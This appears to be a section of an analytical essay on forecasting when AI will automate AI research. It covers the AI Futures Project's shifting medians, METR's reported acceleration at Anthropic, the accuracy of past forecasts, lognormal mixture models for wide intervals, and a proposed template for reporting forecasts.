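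| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | Late 2027 to mid-2028 |

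(The last two rows are inferences. In April the AI Futures Project wrote that both medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier. The November range comes from the team's 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, using a lognormal curve with a log standard deviation of 0.9.)

Until April 2025, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row. An unbiased forecaster should be about as likely to revise in either direction, so the chance of five revisions in a row in the same direction would be about 1 in 16. He was therefore probably biased towards late dates. The cause he gives is that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because people who go into AI safety tend to believe in them already. Correcting for their bias was sensible, but it seems to have given him a worse bias than the one he was correcting for.

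In the 20 months after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then back to about the end of 2027. In January 2026 he thought a TED-AI was about five years away, and ten months later he thought it was about one year away. If new evidence and a rebuilt model can move a median this far in both directions within two years, an interval only two or three years wide was too narrow.

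Other forecasters' timelines swung too, shortening after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, lengthening during 2025 and shortening again in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. The article describes AI itself as having become a bit more useful every month throughout. If that is right, some of the movement in forecasts was noise.

Newspapers made the forecast's 2025 shift to later dates look bigger than it was. Several compared 2027, which had been considered the most likely year when AI 2027 was published, with the new model's output at its median settings, which were Lifland's. One reader of the AI Futures Project saw "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and wrote that he had lost some trust in the team. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years.

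### A 4% surprise

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it felt "somewhat more confident" because its modelling and evidence had improved. Kokotajlo slightly narrowed his forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) because three methods had given him similar dates. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied an acceleration of 1.7 attributable to AI. Even Kokotajlo's model had given that a chance of under 4%.

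Someone who tracks 25 independent quantities, each with a 4% chance of a surprise, should expect about one surprise. But the rest of this model depends on the pace of AI-assisted research, so a surprise there matters more than one about, say, public opinion.

One can estimate how much trust the model should lose. Suppose Kokotajlo had been 90% sure that the model was roughly right, in which case an acceleration of 1.7 had a 4% chance, and had thought it would have a 30% chance if the model was badly wrong. After seeing 1.7, the probability that the model is badly wrong is

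(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

That is a reason to widen the forecast as well as move it. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model, but they also produced a date of February 2027 by keeping the model and discarding the runs that didn't fit.

We can't tell from this surprise whether the model was biased towards slow progress or merely overconfident, since a single miss on the fast side is consistent with both. The result would also be much less surprising if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, because AI's share would then be only about 1.24.

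### The record on questions that have resolved

The best-documented test of short-range AI forecasts is a survey of 421 people who predicted at the start of 2025 how the year would go. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

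| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
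| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark errors are fairly small and go both ways, so there is little sign of bias. But revenue was nearly twice the forecast after only a year, even though these forecasters were unusually bullish about AI. The results can't show whether the forecasters' confidence intervals were the right width, because they are medians, and a median doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster was.

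They also can't show whose long-range forecast is better. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

More conventional experts have tended to expect AI progress later than it came. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Three errors in the same direction suggest bias, but only weakly, because scores on the three benchmarks probably rose for the same reasons. Being a specialist doesn't seem to help much. The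 institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, judged on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

A more recent case is harder to excuse. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, 60% comes to 4% a year. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven, and if the proof reported in November 2026 holds up, the forecast event happened in about the first year.

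Metaculus is the exception. Its median for "weakly general AI" stood around 2026 or 2027 for much of 2023 and 2024, and by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. This drift suggests a bias towards early dates, though some of it would occur without one, because a forecaster who gives even odds of an event by 2026 has to name a later year when 2026 arrives without it. The question also requires one system to pass an odd collection of tests, which AI companies have little reason to attempt. The drift may therefore be due more to how the question defines the milestone than to the pace of AI progress.

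### Four sources of error

A forecast date can be wrong because of noisy measurement, unknown parameters, a wrong model or an undefined milestone. Each has already caused large errors in this field.

Measurements of AI's effect on research are noisy because they rely on self-reports from staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's survey of its own employees and noted that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

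New parameters and a new model structure both changed the forecast when the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025. With the settings at their medians, the date for a Superhuman Coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of this shift to new parameter estimates, another to slower projected growth in chips and staff, and the other three to changes in the model's structure. About two of those three years came from a smaller effect of partly automated research, partly because the project fixed a bug, and one came from counting the computing power that experiments need. The new model gave only a 9% chance to a date before the median of the old model, which nearly the same people had built eight months earlier.

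As for the milestone, AI Impacts got medians of 2047 and 2116 from the same population of researchers by asking about "tasks" and "occupations".

Most published intervals include only some of these errors. The entries below are judgments.

| Forecast | Noisy measurement | Unknown parameters | Wrong model | Undefined milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, raw output | Partly | Yes | No | No |
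| Lifland's and Halstead's adjusted forecasts | Partly | Yes | Partly, by judgment | No |
| November model, filtered to match METR | No; it takes 1.7 as exact | Yes | No | No |
| Expert panel, combined | Partly | Partly | Partly, as experts reason differently | No |
| AI Impacts survey, either headline median | Partly | Partly | Partly | No; the other median shows how much it matters |

Leaving out sources of error can make an interval much too narrow. Suppose the median wait is three years and the estimate is subject to independent, multiplicative lognormal errors from measurement, parameters and model structure, with log standard deviations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 6.5 years with parameter error alone, and from about nine months to 11.5 years with all three.

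Borrowing one expert's interval also makes the range too narrow. On the institute's panel, about half of the total variance in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. If the errors are roughly normal, a typical expert's 80% interval covers only about 64% of the panel's combined distribution, even when it is centered on that distribution.

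A simulation would also leave out errors caused by social pressure on the forecaster. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors gave a date twenty years too late. The usual explanation is that she misjudged the speed of algorithmic progress, but a commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer beforehand. In that case, if she had used a better figure for algorithms, she would have changed some other parameter to keep the result respectable. The commenter didn't know which explanation was true and didn't suspect deliberate deceit. The same pressure could now push forecasts toward earlier dates among people whose friends all expect automation in 2027.

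### Shifting the median or widening the interval

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project know that their model may be wrong, and they have corrected for it in different ways.

Lifland sets his median later than his model's. His first model predicted a Superhuman Coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. In December 2025 he again moved his median later, from late 2030 to mid-2032 for an AC, and his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026 he still lengthened the forecast, but by less than he had for the first model because the new one had been tested more.

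Halstead also shifted his forecast later, but mostly in the tail. He cut his probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of no AC by 2035. A lognormal curve through his two original points has a median in mid-2028 and reaches 90% in 2035. A curve through the corrected points has a median only slightly later, at the end of 2028, but doesn't reach 90% until about 2043.

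In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his median the same but widened his confidence interval at both ends. He gave about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and about a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050.

Kokotajlo's correction is the easiest to defend when the mistakes are unknown, because an unknown mistake can go either way. Lifland's correction assumes that mistakes usually make a model too optimistic. That assumption has some merit, since real projects have steps that modellers forget, but his evidence was one earlier case, and the next big error, in November, went the other way. His treatment of takeoff (the period after coding is automated) seems better, because he could name something the model left out, AI's help in designing and making chips, and he moved the forecast in the direction that omission implied.

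### A worked mixture

One way to allow for a wrong model is to use several. Suppose that in early December 2026 a forecaster considers three accounts of how AI research gets automated, assuming that nobody deliberately slows it down. Each gives a lognormal distribution for the wait:

- On the fast account, the present acceleration compounds. The median wait is 1.5 years, with a log standard deviation of 0.6.
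- The middle account has AI keep improving while the last parts of the job hold out. The median is 6 years and the log standard deviation 0.7.
- On the slow account, today's methods lack something important. The median is 25 years and the log standard deviation 0.6.

If she gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability that AI has automated research within *t* years is

F(t) = 0.5 × Φ(ln(t/1.5)/0.6) + 0.3 × Φ(ln(t/6)/0.7) + 0.2 × Φ(ln(t/25)/0.6)

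where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median is a little over 3 years and the 80% interval runs from about 11 months to 26 years. The single most likely time is only about 13 months away, and the average is about nine years, so the three usual ways of stating "the" date give very different answers.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and the weights are the least certain of them. The table shows what happens when they change.

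| Weights (fast, middle, slow) | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 9 months | 1.8 years | 8 years | 56% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 9 months | 2.0 years | 15 years | 49% |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 11 months | 3.0 years | 17 years | 37% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 11 months | 3.2 years | 26 years | 36% |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 14 months | 7.7 years | 38 years | 22% |

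Changing the weights hardly moves the early end of the interval, but the late end depends almost entirely on the slow account. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the slow account to the middle one brings the 90% date nine years closer and barely changes the median. Two people can therefore agree about the next three years and still publish very different intervals.

A single lognormal curve with the same 10% date and median would reach 90% after 11 years. The other 15 years come from the chance that the slow account is true.

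### Why the late tail is long

The wait for full automation can't be shorter than zero, but it has no upper limit. The causes of delay also tend to reinforce one another. If AI hasn't automated research by the early 2030s, computing power and research staff will probably be growing more slowly by then, so each further step will take longer.

The other reason is that AI may still need new ideas. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that AI is limited in learning continually on the job and in learning from few examples. He thought human-level ability at both could be only a few years away, but also wouldn't have been very surprised if progress so far were only a small fraction of what was needed. He doubts that either ability is necessary for AI to speed up research dramatically. If one is, a benchmark trend can't show how long it will take to develop.

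Trends are a poor guide to the distant future. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, METR's series on task length, which begins with GPT-2 in 2019, supports extrapolation to about 2034 but provides very little evidence about 2045.

### When evidence should widen an interval

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data would narrow the confidence interval. A team member replied that it should in expectation, but that uncertainty "could easily go up", particularly if timelines got longer, because the probability would then spread over more years.

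The mixture shows how this happens. Suppose two years pass without automated research, and the forecaster learns nothing else. Under the fast account, there was a 68% chance of automation by then, so that account's weight falls from 50% to about 25%, while the middle account rises to 44% and the slow one to 31%. The median is now 5.1 years away instead of 3.2, and the 80% interval runs from 5 months to 32 years. Her interval is wider even though she has two more years of data and has updated correctly.

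A forecaster should also widen her interval after an event that was very unlikely under her model, in either direction. She should narrow it when several methods agree only if those methods could have disagreed. The three methods that reassured Kokotajlo in August shared many inputs, so their agreement was weaker evidence.

### How far one redacted report should move a forecast

Nearly everyone who shortened their timelines in November 2026 did so at least partly because of METR's report on Anthropic, but the report's redactions leave readers little to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says METR concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements.

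How much a forecaster should update depends mostly on how often such an investigation would mistakenly find that the pace had doubled. Suppose she gave the fast account a 30% chance of being true before the report. She thinks the chance of a real doubling by now was 50% if that account is true and 5% if it is not.

| Chance of finding a doubling that isn't real | Weight on the fast account after the report |
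|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 20% | 52% |

In the last row, the report has a probability of 0.60 if the fast account is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 0.24 if it is false (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), so it is only 2.5 times as likely if the account is true. People who agree about everything else can reach very different conclusions because they trust METR to different degrees. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who believes the acceleration is real, also asked for far more concrete evidence.

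The update should affect the two ends of the interval differently. If the forecaster raises her weight on the fast account from 30% to 52% and keeps the middle and slow accounts in the same 3-to-2 ratio, her median falls from 5.8 years to 3, but her 90% date moves only from 32 years to 25. One report about one company's past year can't rule out obstacles that would appear only later.

A second investigation would be more useful than further argument about the first. If METR found the same thing at OpenAI, with an independent 20% chance of error, the weight on the fast account would rise from 52% to about 73%. An investigation there might also settle much of the disagreement with Naam, whose evidence comes from OpenAI and Google.

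### Decisions under a wide interval

An interval as wide as 11 months to 26 years can still inform decisions, because few of them need the whole interval. Lifland gives the example of law school in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. A student might think there is about a 10% chance that AGI arrives while she is studying, which would make her regret going, and expect to be glad of the degree if AGI arrives later. She needs only that probability, and she can't avoid guessing it, because enrolling and not enrolling both depend on a view about timelines.

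Governments can reason in the same way. For example, a security programme that takes two years to build might be worth its cost if there is at least a 10% chance of automated AI research by then. In the mixture table that chance ranges from 22% to 56%, so the programme is worth building under every set of weights, even though the medians differ by about six years and the 90% dates by 30.

Other choices do depend on the weights. Suppose a foundation is choosing between projects that produce results in two years and projects that need ten. The original weights give a 36% chance that full automation arrives within two years and a 26% chance that it takes more than ten, so the foundation should probably fund some of both. Zvi similarly advises that a plan should work if superintelligence comes in 2027 and have a fallback in case it comes later.

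### A reporting template

A forecast should include an explicit probability that the milestone never arrives, because this changes the percentiles. If the forecaster adds a 5% chance of never to the mixture, her median moves from 3.2 to 3.5 years and her 90% date moves from 26 to 37 years. If she adds a chance of 10% or more, she has no 90% date and should say so.

A forecaster should also write down in advance which evidence would change the forecast and, ideally, how far the forecast would move. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later. For example, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less evidence for longer ones.

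The entries here use the illustrative mixture with a 5% chance of never.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | The leading AI company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, in the judgment of outside evaluators with access to its data |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown |
| 10th percentile | November 2027 |
| 50th percentile | Mid-2030 |
| 90th percentile | About 2064 |
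| Probability of never | 5% |
| Evidence for an earlier date | Evaluators find an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 or more at a second company: raise the fast account from 50% to about 70% |
| Evidence for a later date | At the end of 2027, Anthropic's total acceleration is below 1.3 and OpenAI's agents still reach 80% success only on tasks under half an hour: cut the fast account to 30% or less |
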